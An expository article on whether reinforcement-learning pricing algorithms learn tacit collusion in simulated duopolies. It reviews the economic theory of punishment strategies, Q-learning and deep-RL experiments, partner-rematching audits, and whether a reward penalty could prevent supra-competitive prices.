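# Tacit collusion between learning algorithms, and whether a reward penalty can prevent it

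## What tacit collusion is, and what a penalty would have to detect

Tacit collusion occurs when rival sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. The idea comes from the economics of markets with few sellers and long predates pricing software. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes it as the ability of such sellers to coordinate on higher prices or profits, at consumers' expense, without an explicit agreement. Unlike a cartel, which needs a meeting or a message, tacit collusion requires only that the sellers can watch each other's prices and expect to keep competing in the same market.

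Pricing software has renewed interest in tacit collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. In the paper's own experiment, simulated sellers, each pursuing only its own profit, learned by trial and error to charge well above the competitive price. The sellers were not instructed to cooperate and could not exchange messages.

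An agent of this kind learns whatever its reward favours, so an obvious remedy is a reward penalty, an amount the designer subtracts from the reward during training to discourage collusion. The objection is that collusion is a property of the sellers' joint behaviour, and that no term in one seller's reward can capture it. Whether the objection holds depends on what information the penalty may use and how collusion is defined. A market with two sellers is enough to show both dependencies.

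### Two sellers, one round

In the model that Calvano and colleagues took as their baseline, two sellers set their prices at the same moment, and each customer buys from one of them or from neither. Seller 1 sells the quantity

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

and earns (p₁ − c) × q₁. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, c is the cost of one unit, a is the quality of each product and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different the products are: as it shrinks, customers care less about which product they get and more about which is cheaper. Economists call this logit demand. With a = 2, c = 1, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0, the last term in the bracket equals 1, and q₁ is simply the fraction of customers who choose seller 1.

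The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, about 1.473, at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. The monopoly price, about 1.925, maximises the two sellers' joint profit.

| Situation | Prices | Share of customers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the Nash price | 1.473 and 1.473 | 0.47 each | 0.22 each |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 and 1.925 | 0.36 each | 0.34 each |
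| One undercuts the monopoly price | 1.66 and 1.925 | 0.62 and 0.22 | 0.41 and 0.20 |

At the monopoly price, those who still buy pay more, and the fraction of customers who buy nothing rises from about 6 percent to 27 percent.

Sellers that meet only once cannot sustain the monopoly price of 1.925. If one seller charges it, the other earns the most, 0.41, by charging 1.66, which leaves the first with less than it would make under open competition. The best reply to 1.66 is about 1.55, and each further best reply is lower until the price reaches 1.473.

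Researchers place outcomes between the two benchmarks on a scale from 0 (Nash) to 1 (monopoly). The measure is called the profit gain when computed from profits and a price index when computed from prices. The two can differ because profit climbs steeply just above the Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price. If both sellers charge 1.70, for example, the price index is 0.50 and the profit gain is 0.71.

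### Many rounds, and a threat

Repetition changes the calculation because a seller can make its future prices depend on what its rival does today. Suppose both sellers discount the future by a factor of 0.95 per round. A profit of 1 in the next round is then worth 0.95 now, and a profit of 1 in every round, starting today, is worth 20. Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) gave the classic strategy, in which a seller charges the high price until either seller departs from it, then charges the Nash price forever.

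Against a rival that follows this rule, a seller that keeps to the monopoly price earns 0.3375 a round, worth 6.75 in all. A seller that undercuts earns 0.41 once and 0.223 in every later round, worth about 4.65. It gains 0.07 in the first round but loses 0.11 in each round after it. The threat of punishment is credible because, once both sellers are at the Nash price, neither can earn more by charging anything else. Undercutting is more profitable only for very impatient sellers, with a discount factor below about 0.39; Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.40.

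Deterring price cuts in this market takes far less than permanent punishment. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2018) analyzes a "punish T times" strategy, in which a price cut brings T rounds of competitive pricing before both sellers return to the high price. Without discounting, the threat deters undercutting if T exceeds the one-round gain from undercutting divided by the per-round loss during punishment. With the numbers above, that ratio is about 0.65, so one round at the Nash price is enough. One round is still enough with a discount factor of 0.95.

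Punishments can also be harsher than competition. Abreu (1986), in *Extremal equilibria of oligopolistic supergames*, showed that the best symmetric punishments have a stick-and-carrot form, with a short spell of very low prices followed by a return to the high one. Suppose the stick in the duopoly is one round in which both sellers charge their cost of 1 and earn nothing. A seller could cheat in that round by charging about 1.32, for a profit of 0.07. But if cheating restarts the punishment, the seller gives up 0.34 in the following round, so it does better to comply. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that sellers carry out a punishment that hurts them too because failing to do so would prolong it. In this market, the stick can sustain the monopoly price at discount factors as low as about 0.22.

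In all these schemes, the most a seller can gain in one round by deviating must be no more than what it loses from the resulting punishment. This must hold at every point, including the middle of a punishment. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) takes this condition from Abreu's theory. A reward-punishment scheme, in the strict sense, is a set of strategies that keeps prices high by meeting it.

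### How a learning seller might get there

Friedman and Abreu reasoned about sellers that understand the game. A Q-learning agent starts with no such understanding. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a: a running estimate of the long-run value of taking that action in that state. In the duopoly, the action is one of 15 prices and the state is the pair of prices from the previous round. That makes 225 states and 3,375 entries. After each round the agent revises the single entry it has just used:

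Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + δ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The reward r is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and δ is the discount factor. The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate. With α = 0.15, an old entry of 6.00, a profit of 0.34 and a best next entry of 6.50 give a new value of about 6.08. The agent usually picks the price with the highest entry, but occasionally picks one at random to keep testing the alternatives. In the baseline experiment, these random picks become rarer over time.

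The rival's behaviour enters the rule only through the agent's own profit and the next state. The rule doesn't refer to the rival's profits or to any shared plan, but a threat of retaliation can still affect the values the agent learns. Undercutting is worth 0.41 plus 0.95 times the value of the next state. If keeping to the monopoly price is worth 6.75, undercutting scores lower if the next state is worth less than about 6.67, just over one percent below 6.75. Mild retaliation is therefore enough to give the high price the higher value in a patient agent's table.

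Two such agents are not guaranteed to reach this point, or any stable one. The proof that Q-learning finds an optimal policy assumes a fixed environment, but here each agent's environment includes another agent that is still learning.

### Two meanings of collusion

An undercut can have a low entry in the table because it pays badly against this rival. The entry can also be low by mistake, because the agent tried the undercut too rarely, or at an unlucky moment, and never corrected the estimate. Prices are high in both cases. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices genuine collusion if they rest on punishment and spurious collusion if they result from missed opportunities.

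Under Harrington's definition, firms collude only when they use strategies that reward a rival for keeping to a high price and punish it for abandoning it. The high price is a result of collusion, but it can also have other causes, such as government regulation. Any seller can raise its own price unaided, but sellers collude only if each one's pricing rule causes the others to price high. The definition can apply to software because it does not require intent, since one firm's conduct can cause another's without either being aware of it.

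Others use "collusion" for any price above the Nash price, whatever the cause; the neutral term is "supra-competitive". Calvano and colleagues' 2020 paper gives the example of Waltman and Kaymak, who in 2008 reported collusion among Q-learning firms that chose how much to produce. Some of those firms had no memory of past rounds and gave no weight to future ones, so they could not punish each other or be deterred by punishment, yet they restricted output even more than the other firms.

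*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) turns the strict definition into three conditions to check. When one agent deviates, the others must respond by lowering their mark-ups in a way that hurts the deviator. Short-sighted agents must be unable to sustain the high prices. Deviating must also be profitable in the short run, since otherwise the threat of punishment has nothing to deter.

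A customer who pays 1.925 is no better off if the collusion is spurious, but the distinction determines what a penalty can target. A penalty on threats does nothing about prices that result from a learning failure, whereas a change to the learning process may. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found that the spurious collusion of memoryless algorithms is so sensitive to the timing of price updates that it is unlikely in many markets. Punishment schemes were much more robust when the algorithms could respond to a rival's current price.

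The definition also changes how many cases count as collusion. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained a different kind of learning algorithm in a similar duopoly and found that punishments made one-round deviations unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations. Where prices were high but punishments did not make deviating unprofitable, the profitable deviations typically gained a seller only hundredths of a percent. A strict yes-or-no test would classify those cases as competitive, although the sellers had almost nothing to gain by competing.

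### What the penalty may depend on

A reward penalty replaces the reward r in the update rule with

r′ = r − λ × C

where C is a cost that measures the unwanted conduct and λ sets its weight against profit. The claim that no reward term captures tacit collusion is incomplete until one says what C may depend on. It could be a function of the agent's own price, of the joint outcome of all the agents, or of the agent's own policy, meaning the whole rule by which it maps what it observes to the price it charges.

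If the penalty C depends only on the agent's own price, the claim is correct. In the duopoly above, 1.925 is the monopoly price, but if both sellers' unit cost rises from 1 to about 1.53, it becomes the Nash price, with no collusion. Whether a price is collusive also depends on the rival's price, even when costs don't change. Two sellers that both charge 1.66 have a profit gain of about 0.61, but 1.66 is also the most profitable response to a rival charging 1.925. A penalty large enough to discourage the shared price of 1.66 would also discourage this undercutting.

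A designer who knew all the costs and the demand curve could set C to take effect at prices above 1.473, and prices would fall. This would be a price cap, and it would need revision whenever costs changed. Watching prices over time would not help much either. Harrington points out that petrol stations facing the same wholesale price will raise their prices together when crude oil becomes more expensive, and that the same pattern would appear if one station raised its price as an invitation to collude and the others accepted.

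If C may depend on the joint outcome, the claim is false, at least in simulation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes negative rewards for learning agents whenever a monitor detects collusive patterns, and presents a model of competing platforms in which the level of collusion falls towards zero as the penalty grows. Such a penalty requires someone who can observe the whole market and knows what competition would look like in it. It also penalizes each agent for what the others do. When the seller at 1.66 faces a rival at 1.925, the average price is far above the Nash level, so a penalty based on the average would fall on a seller that is already competing as hard as it profitably can. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues that any notion of collusion must leave a single player some way to not collude. "Collusion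 is a two-way thing," he told Quanta Magazine for *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*.

The open case is a penalty that depends on the agent's own policy. In the duopoly, a policy is a list of 225 prices, one for each pair of prices in the previous round, and that list contains any threat the agent makes. Sivachandran and Paleja's penalty is of this type because their C measures how much an agent's pricing shifts after a rival cuts its price.

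But sellers also react to price cuts in ordinary competition. Suppose a seller always plays the best one-round reply to its rival's last price. When the rival drops from 1.925 to 1.66, this seller drops from 1.66 to 1.55. A seller using Friedman's strategy would respond to the same cut by charging 1.473. Both strategies lower the price, and in that round the retaliatory price is only 0.08 below the best one-round reply.

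A penalty based only on reactions to rivals can also miss a threat. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) showed that algorithms can learn schemes in which each seller's price is independent of its rival's actions. A seller that cuts its price punishes itself by charging low prices afterward, which is enough to make the cut unattractive. A penalty would therefore also have to cover the agent's response to its own past prices.

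A threat has no effect unless the rival responds to it. If Friedman's strategy is paired with a seller that always charges the Nash price, both charge 1.473 from the second round on, even though Friedman's strategy still contains the threat of punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) therefore separates deterrence, which it treats as a property of an agent, from coordination that exists only within a particular pair. A penalty on one agent's policy has something to detect if high prices come from deterrence, but may have nothing to detect if they come from how two policies happen to fit together.

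## Q-learning sellers in a simulated duopoly

Before 2020, most simulations of learning sellers reported only how high prices went. Calvano and colleagues also examined the strategies behind the prices and found the first clear evidence that independent agents can learn to punish a price cut. Much of the later work on algorithmic collusion repeats, varies or disputes their experiment.

### The experiment

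In the duopoly described above, each seller chooses from 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 (just below the Nash price) to 1.97 (just above the monopoly price). Each Q-table starts with the values the seller would expect against a rival that prices at random. In round t, a seller picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), so a larger β makes exploration decline faster.

The simulations covered every combination of 100 values of the learning rate α, from 0.025 to 0.25, and 100 values of β, up to 2 × 10⁻⁵, which sets how quickly sellers stop choosing prices at random. Each pair was run for 1,000 sessions. Most of the detailed results use α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶. With that β, a seller still prices at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 rounds, and about 2 percent of the time after a million. Random choices alone update each of the 3,375 entries in a seller's table about 20 times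 on average.

A session ended once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 rounds in a row, or after a billion rounds. Nearly all sessions met the first condition. They needed about 400,000 rounds when exploration was brief and several million when it was extensive. At the midpoint of the parameter grid, the average was 850,000.

The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the grid, and 0.85 at the parameters the authors studied in detail. Prices rarely reached the monopoly level. In just over a quarter of sessions, both sellers settled on the same price, most often 1.78, which has a price index of only 0.68 but a profit gain of about 0.87. In another 37 percent, the sellers held steady at different prices, and in the rest they cycled, usually between two pairs of prices.

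The authors then changed one feature of the market at a time:

| Change to the baseline | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.50 | 0.76 |
| One seller's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Random demand shocks, moderate (a₀ varies by 0.15) | 0.80 |
| Random demand shocks, larger (a₀ varies by 0.25) | 0.70 |
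| Another seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 0.16 |

Part of the drop with more sellers comes from the larger table, which has about 50,000 entries for three sellers and over 750,000 for four. With more exploration, three sellers reached nearly 0.75. Unequal costs lowered joint profit mainly because the sellers split the gains in favour of the less efficient one. Random entry weakened collusion itself the most, as punishments became mild and a sizable share of price cuts became profitable.

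Varying the discount factor tests whether the sellers have learned to consider future profits. Very impatient sellers should compete, and the profit gain did fall steadily to 0.16 as the discount factor fell. That is close to the 0.12 that sellers would earn by rounding the Nash price up to the next price on the grid. Sellers without memory also priced almost competitively. Below a discount factor of 0.35, however, the profit gain rose slightly again, contrary to the prediction. The authors suspect that a low discount factor makes new experience overwrite old estimates too quickly.

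None of these variations includes a lasting change in one seller's costs. If there were such a change, the rival could not distinguish whether the seller cut its price because its costs had fallen or because it had abandoned the high price.

### The forced price cut

Once a session had settled, the authors overrode one seller for a single round and made it charge the price that would earn it the most in that round. The rival followed its learned policy throughout, and the first seller returned to its own policy in the next round.

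In the sessions where both sellers charged 1.78, each earned about 0.32. A cut to 1.58 raised one seller's profit to about 0.35 for one round. In the next round, the rival dropped its price by 13 percent, to about 1.54, while the first seller charged about 1.55, and each earned roughly 0.25. Both then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases they returned to the old level after five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the first seller's discounted profit by about 3 percent. Across all 1,000 sessions, the punishment made this kind of price cut unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time.

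The rival's drop to 1.54 does not by itself show punishment, because the best one-round reply to 1.58 in this market is about 1.52, so a seller that was simply competing would have gone slightly lower. The responses to other price cuts are stronger evidence. The rival goes to the same 1.54 whether the first seller cuts to 1.43 or only to 1.74, although the best one-round reply to 1.74 is about 1.59. After the cut to 1.74, the first seller also lowers its own price again, to about 1.55, when the last price it observed from its rival was still 1.78.

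Calvano and colleagues argue that a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not overshoot like this, and that the first seller must have learned to expect retaliation. They also report that harsher responses were correlated with higher profits across the parameter grid, with a coefficient of 0.76. Later experiments have cast doubt on whether this pattern is punishment.

The learned strategies differ from the textbook ones. Friedman's permanent punishment never appeared. The authors think exploration explains this, because a seller that experiments will eventually cut its price by chance, and permanent punishment would then keep both sellers at low prices. The pattern is closer to Abreu's stick and carrot, but the punishment is milder, with prices staying above the Nash level, and the recovery is gradual. In 92 percent of sessions, the sellers returned to their usual prices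 from all 225 possible starting points.

### How close the sellers come to a best response

A forced price cut tests only the deviations the experimenter thinks of. For a fuller check, the authors froze one seller's policy and calculated the true long-run value of every price in every state against that policy. They then compared the resulting best response with the policy the other seller had learned.

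In 50.5 percent of sessions, both sellers were playing best responses at the prices they charged, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The share was 67 percent where prices were constant, 29 percent where they followed a two-round cycle and under 3 percent for longer cycles. The failures were small, with a seller giving up 0.2 percent of its attainable profit on average, often because the ideal price fell between two prices on the grid. Sessions that reached equilibrium had almost the same profit gain as the full set, 0.854 against 0.849. The high prices therefore do not depend on sellers overlooking a profitable alternative, which was the doubt about Waltman and Kaymak's earlier results.

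Very few sessions met Abreu's stricter condition, which applies in every state. The average loss over all 225 states was still below 2 percent, but a test for collusion that required perfectly credible threats would find almost no collusion in this experiment. Any usable test, or any penalty based on one, must therefore allow some deviation from perfect credibility.

### Sellers that take turns

Real sellers seldom change their prices at the same time. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices, each seeing only the rival's current price. The products are identical, production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller serves the whole market, with demand equal to 1 minus the price. If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 0.5, each earns 0.125 per round.

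In the baseline, the sellers chose among seven prices from 0 to 1 and learned for 500,000 rounds. Of 1,000 runs, 667 ended in a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither seller could do better against the other's policy. In 241 of those, the sellers reached the monopoly price. When Klein forced one seller to cut its price in these 241 runs, a price war followed and left that seller worse off. In each run the price then jumped straight back to 0.5. The number of rounds before the jump varied between runs, so the average price rose gradually, as it had in the earlier experiment.

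With a finer grid of 25 prices, almost no runs ended in equilibrium. Instead, the sellers mostly fell into a cycle, undercutting each other in small steps until one raised its price sharply and the decline began again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, and petrol prices often follow one. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but the same seller always made the costly jump. The other took advantage of it and often earned at least as much as it would have if both had charged the monopoly price.

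Only the seller that benefited was playing a best response. The seller that kept resetting the price had failed to learn a better strategy, so this outcome is closer to spurious than to genuine collusion. Calvano and colleagues' sellers were less affected by a finer price grid, keeping a profit gain of 0.70 with 100 prices. They moved simultaneously and could also react to their own past prices. When Klein let the alternating sellers react to their own past prices too, profits rose moderately, but learning took longer and fewer runs reached equilibrium.

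### Algorithms that collude less

Q-learning with a table is a simple method, and the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that it is widespread in commercial pricing. Even small changes to the method can eliminate collusion. The survey cites work in which Q-learning sellers did not collude when they kept exploring at a high enough rate. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work in which collusion also broke down when exploration favoured low prices.

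Collusion also depends on which value estimates a seller updates after each round. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) analyzes two sellers that choose between a high and a low price. If each seller updates only its estimate for the price it just charged, the pair can return to the high price after a period of competition. If each also updates its estimate for the price it didn't charge, using the profit it would have earned, competition is permanent once it starts.

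Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared table-based Q-learning with two methods that use neural networks. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the same values as the table, but learns from random samples of stored experience. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the pricing policy directly, in small steps. In Calvano and colleagues' duopoly, the profit gain was around 0.6 for pairs of table-based sellers, 0.1 for DQN and close to 0 for PPO. The gap was narrower in a market with limited production capacity, at about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.34.

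Deng and colleagues suggest that sampling old experience at random breaks up the runs of similar rounds in which a table-based seller settles on a high price. They also paired an untrained DQN seller with a table-based seller whose policy they had trained and then frozen. The frozen seller kept charging about 1.80, while the DQN seller learned to charge 1.60 and earned more than its share of monopoly profit. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 finding that a trained seller leaves its opponent almost nothing to exploit. The tables in the later study may have been less well trained, or their threats may have worked only against the partner they had learned with.

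Sellers that use neural networks can still collude. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, simulated airlines with a fixed number of seats to sell over 20 rounds. The sellers colluded, although in theory collusion should unravel in this setting. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last round, which removes the threat in the round before it, and so on back to the start. On a collusion index that averages the two profit gains with extra weight on the lower one, PPO reached 0.43 and DQN 0.23. DQN sellers cut their prices only near the end of the sale, as if they had learned just the last steps of this reasoning. When one DQN seller was forced to cut its price, its rival responded weakly, and the deviating seller roughly broke even.

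PPO also gives conflicting results within the same duopoly. Frick reports profit gains above 0.80 after only about 5,000 rounds, while Deng and colleagues found almost none. In Frick's runs, the PPO sellers charged high prices whatever the rival did, so they did not punish price cuts. The two studies set up the algorithm differently, with 15 fixed prices in one and a continuous range in the other, so the choice of algorithm alone is a poor guide to whether sellers will collude. This also weakens the case for rules that permit some learning methods and ban others.

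### Whether learning takes too long

A common objection to all these results is that the algorithms learn too slowly for a real market. Each round must give customers time to react to the new price before the seller can learn from its profit. If a round lasts five minutes, 850,000 rounds take about eight years; if it lasts an hour, they take 97. For much of that time the seller would lose profit by charging random prices. Costs, demand and competitors would also have to stay the same.

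The discount factor causes a related problem. At 0.95 per hourly round, a profit one day away is worth only 29 percent of the same profit now, which makes the simulated sellers far more impatient than any firm. A realistic hourly value would be very close to 1, but both Calvano et al. and Klein found that Q-learning starts to fail at such values.

In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, prices started to rise long before the sellers had finished learning. The researchers compared these sellers with hypothetical ones that charged the Nash price whenever they were not exploring. The learning sellers charged more from early on, although the difference was modest at first.

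Another answer to the objection is that firms can train their software in a simulated market before using it in a real one. A complete session takes a few seconds of computing time. But the simulation may not match the real market, and success in pricing, unlike in a board game, depends on coordinating with a particular opponent. The same authors found that sellers trained with one partner lost most of their coordination when they met another. Offline training therefore answers the objection only if rivals happen to train in compatible ways or can adapt to one another quickly.

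Faster algorithms are the most direct answer. Frick notes that a table-based seller cannot learn to collude while its rival is still pricing at random, because such a rival does not punish price cuts. Frick used soft actor-critic, a neural-network method that applies what it learns about one price to similar prices and explores less where it is already confident. These sellers reached supra-competitive prices in about 50,000 rounds, and in the successful cases they punished price cuts and then gradually returned to high prices. Giving a seller an economic model, so that it can work out what other prices would have earned, also speeds up learning but typically leads to the Nash price.

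The increase in speed came with weaker collusion. The average profit gain was about 0.30, below the 0.40 that random pricing would produce. After 50,000 rounds, 36 percent of price cuts were unprofitable, but this is weak evidence that sellers had learned to punish them. The figure was already 41 percent after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the Nash level, and a cut from the Nash price can be unprofitable even without punishment. If each round lasts an hour, 50,000 rounds still take almost six years.

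The objection is weaker where rounds are short. Calvano and colleagues note that in financial markets, millions of interactions could take days or even hours. Their model does not apply directly to these markets, because supply and demand work differently there and individual traders usually have less power over prices. But trading volumes are large enough that even a small effect on prices could bring large profits.

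## The same sellers tested with new partners

Firms that train their pricing software offline will usually deploy it against rivals that trained elsewhere. In 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether high prices persist when sellers change partners. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers for two million rounds each in Calvano and colleagues' duopoly, then froze every policy.

With their own partners, the frozen sellers had an average price index of 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78. They also reacted to a forced price cut much as the original sellers had. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, by 0.30 on average. In 98 percent of pairs, both sellers returned to their earlier prices, typically within about five rounds.

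### Changing partners

The researchers then randomly matched sellers from different training runs 2,000 times. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a price of about 1.53, and in 7 percent of the matches prices were below the Nash level. Sellers that had settled at the same price with their old partners reached an index of only 0.138 together, so disagreement over which high price to charge does not explain the drop.

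That last figure is an average over all 225 starting states. Two sellers that had each settled at 1.78 would keep charging it if they started there, because both tables have the same entry for that pair of prices. From most other states, the new pair did not reach 1.78, because its sellers did not share the matching moves that had led the old partners there.

Simple scripted opponents did not restore high prices either. Against nine of them, the sellers' average price index was 0.155. Even when the opponent charged the monopoly price in every round, the index was only 0.22, which corresponds to a price of about 1.57. The most profitable price against such an opponent is 1.66, so the sellers were undercutting it by more than would maximize their profit.

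Calvano and colleagues had already paired trained sellers with new partners in their 2020 experiment, but with learning left on and exploration switched off. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum and Zahn also found that collusion broke down when trained policies met in a new environment, and that further learning restored it, but only for that environment.

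Breaking up a pair therefore lowers prices only until the sellers adapt. But at one round per hour, even 30,000 rounds of adapting would take more than three years.

In a 2022 version of Eschenbaum and Zahn's work, written with Filip Mellgren, collusion survived a change of partner when each seller could see only its own last price. Each seller then had less of its old partner's behaviour to overfit to. But such a seller cannot react to its rival, so a penalty on reactions to price cuts would have nothing to measure.

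Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, matched trained algorithms with human sellers. In markets with two sellers, prices stayed level or rose as algorithms replaced people. The most successful algorithms had learned a readable rule called win-stay, lose-shift. In the simplest version, which has one high price and one low price, a seller charges the high price if both sellers chose the same price in the last round, and the low price otherwise. A seller can use a rule like this with a new partner, so learned pricing need not lead to the collapse seen in the 2026 audit.

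### Whether the reaction is a punishment

A seller that cuts its price to deter undercutting has no obvious reason to cut it when its partner charges more. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for one round. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, its partner then cut its own price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and prices recovered as they had after an undercut.

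In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) had already found that price rises set off price wars. Some of their algorithms even settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punished departures from them. They point out that equilibrium theory allows this, because a strategy may prescribe low prices after any departure from the agreed path. However, there is no documented case of human cartel members punishing one another for charging more.

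The return to high prices is weaker evidence of punishment than it looks. Once both policies are frozen, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so every sequence of prices must eventually repeat. In each of 914 pairs of sellers (89 percent), every state eventually led to the same pattern, either a constant price for each seller or a cycle of prices, so prices would return after any disturbance. Untrained pairs, whose tables were filled with random values, also returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for trained pairs. Trained pairs took about 5 rounds to return, and untrained pairs took about 14.

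Sellers that punish undercutting can also have a single resting point. If both sellers follow win-stay, lose-shift, an undercut leads to one round of low prices, and then both return to the high price. They end up at the high price from any starting state. If the sellers are patient, these strategies form a collusive equilibrium. The 89 percent figure therefore weakens the original evidence for punishment, but it doesn't show that punishment is absent.

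The sellers also faced an opponent that really would punish undercutting. It followed Friedman's strategy, starting from a high price and switching permanently to competition once undercut. Of the 2,048 sellers, 77 percent undercut it within four rounds. Sellers that took the threat into account would have kept their prices high. But a frozen seller is adapted to the prices at which it settled with its old partner, so if the opponent starts from a different price, the seller may cut its own for the same reason that it cut after a forced price rise.

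Another test compared each seller's replies with the best one-round reply to the rival's last price. The average rank correlation was only 0.18. This is weaker evidence about whether sellers punish price cuts, because a seller that met every cut with the same low price would also show almost no correlation.

The table format does not explain why the learned tables lack a clear rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment strategies by hand into tables of the same size, and both worked as intended. One charges the Nash price for as long as the rival undercuts. The other punishes permanently, using its own last price as a record that punishment has begun. The entries in both tables formed clean blocks of high and low prices, whereas the learned tables showed no recognizable pattern away from the resting point.

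### Whether undercutting pays

In the audit's most important results, a seller forced to make the most profitable one-round undercut lost money overall in 92 percent of pairs. On average, the seller gained 0.035 in that round and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterward. These results agree with the original experiment.

But the forced seller resumes its old policy after one round, so a seller that could also choose all its later prices might do better. With the partner's policy frozen, finding the best plan is an ordinary optimization problem with 225 states, which the researchers solved exactly. The best plan earned 17.5 percent more on average than the learned policy. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and only one pair had both sellers doing so.

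An invented example shows how a single undercut can lose money while a longer plan is profitable. Suppose two sellers each charge 1.78 and earn 0.32 per round. Through an accident of training, one of them also charges 1.89 whenever it charged 1.89 in the previous round and its partner charged 1.66. If the partner can reach that state, it can keep charging 1.66 and earn 0.40 per round. Even if getting there takes five rounds at a profit of only 0.25, the plan is worth about 13 percent more than staying at 1.78. A partner that undercuts once and then returns to its old policy never reaches that state, so it loses profit when the other seller reacts and never earns the higher profit.

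Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the missed profit to fading exploration. As random prices become rare, the sellers keep visiting the same few states. Entries for the other states keep their starting values or reflect a few old experiences. Chica, Guo and Lerman derive conditions on the learned values under which sellers keep prices above the competitive level once experimentation ends (*Learning to Charge More*, 2025).

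The audit suggests that the result is a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player's beliefs are correct about everything it observes, but may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. A Nash equilibrium is more demanding because it requires that no player could do better with a different plan against the opponent's actual strategy.

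A learning algorithm can find these profitable plans when its rival's strategy stays fixed. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* froze one seller's strategy while the other kept learning, and the learner exploited the frozen seller with a plan more complex than a single undercut. The same weakness may explain why the DQN seller in Deng and colleagues' experiment could profit from a frozen table-based seller.

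The audit cites results from finer price grids as further support for this account. With the same two million rounds of training, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.24 with 100. But a table for 100 prices has a million entries, so the sellers could try each one only about twice. An index of 0.24 also corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) calculates to be the best price against a rival that prices at random. These sellers may have learned little beyond how to respond to random prices, in which case the results from finer grids are better evidence about the effects of short training than about coordination.

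The 17.5 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the 2020 finding that both sellers played best responses in half of the sessions and that the average loss was 0.2 percent. Differences in training explain part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after a fixed number of rounds and restarted the sellers from random prices every 10,000 rounds. When they retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule and no restarts, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent.

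They attribute the rest to a difference in measurement. They read the 2020 procedure as testing whether a seller at its resting point could gain by changing one price and then resuming its learned policy. If so, the two results are compatible. But the 2020 paper describes a comparison with each seller's best response to its rival's policy. If this was the full best response, half of the original sessions contained no profitable plan, and five retrained pairs are too few to overturn that finding.

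### A market with only two prices

Den Boer and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by limiting the duopoly to two prices, Nash and monopoly. Each seller then has only 16 possible strategies, so they could check all 256 pairs for equilibrium. They found at most three equilibria. In one, both sellers always charge the Nash price. In the other two, which involve punishment, both use Friedman's strategy or both use win-stay, lose-shift.

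They then ran 1,000 simulations with a discount factor of 0.95:

| Where the sellers ended up | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both use win-stay, lose-shift | 41% |
| Both use Friedman's strategy | 2.4% |
| Both always charge the Nash price | 3.6% |
| Not in equilibrium | 53% |

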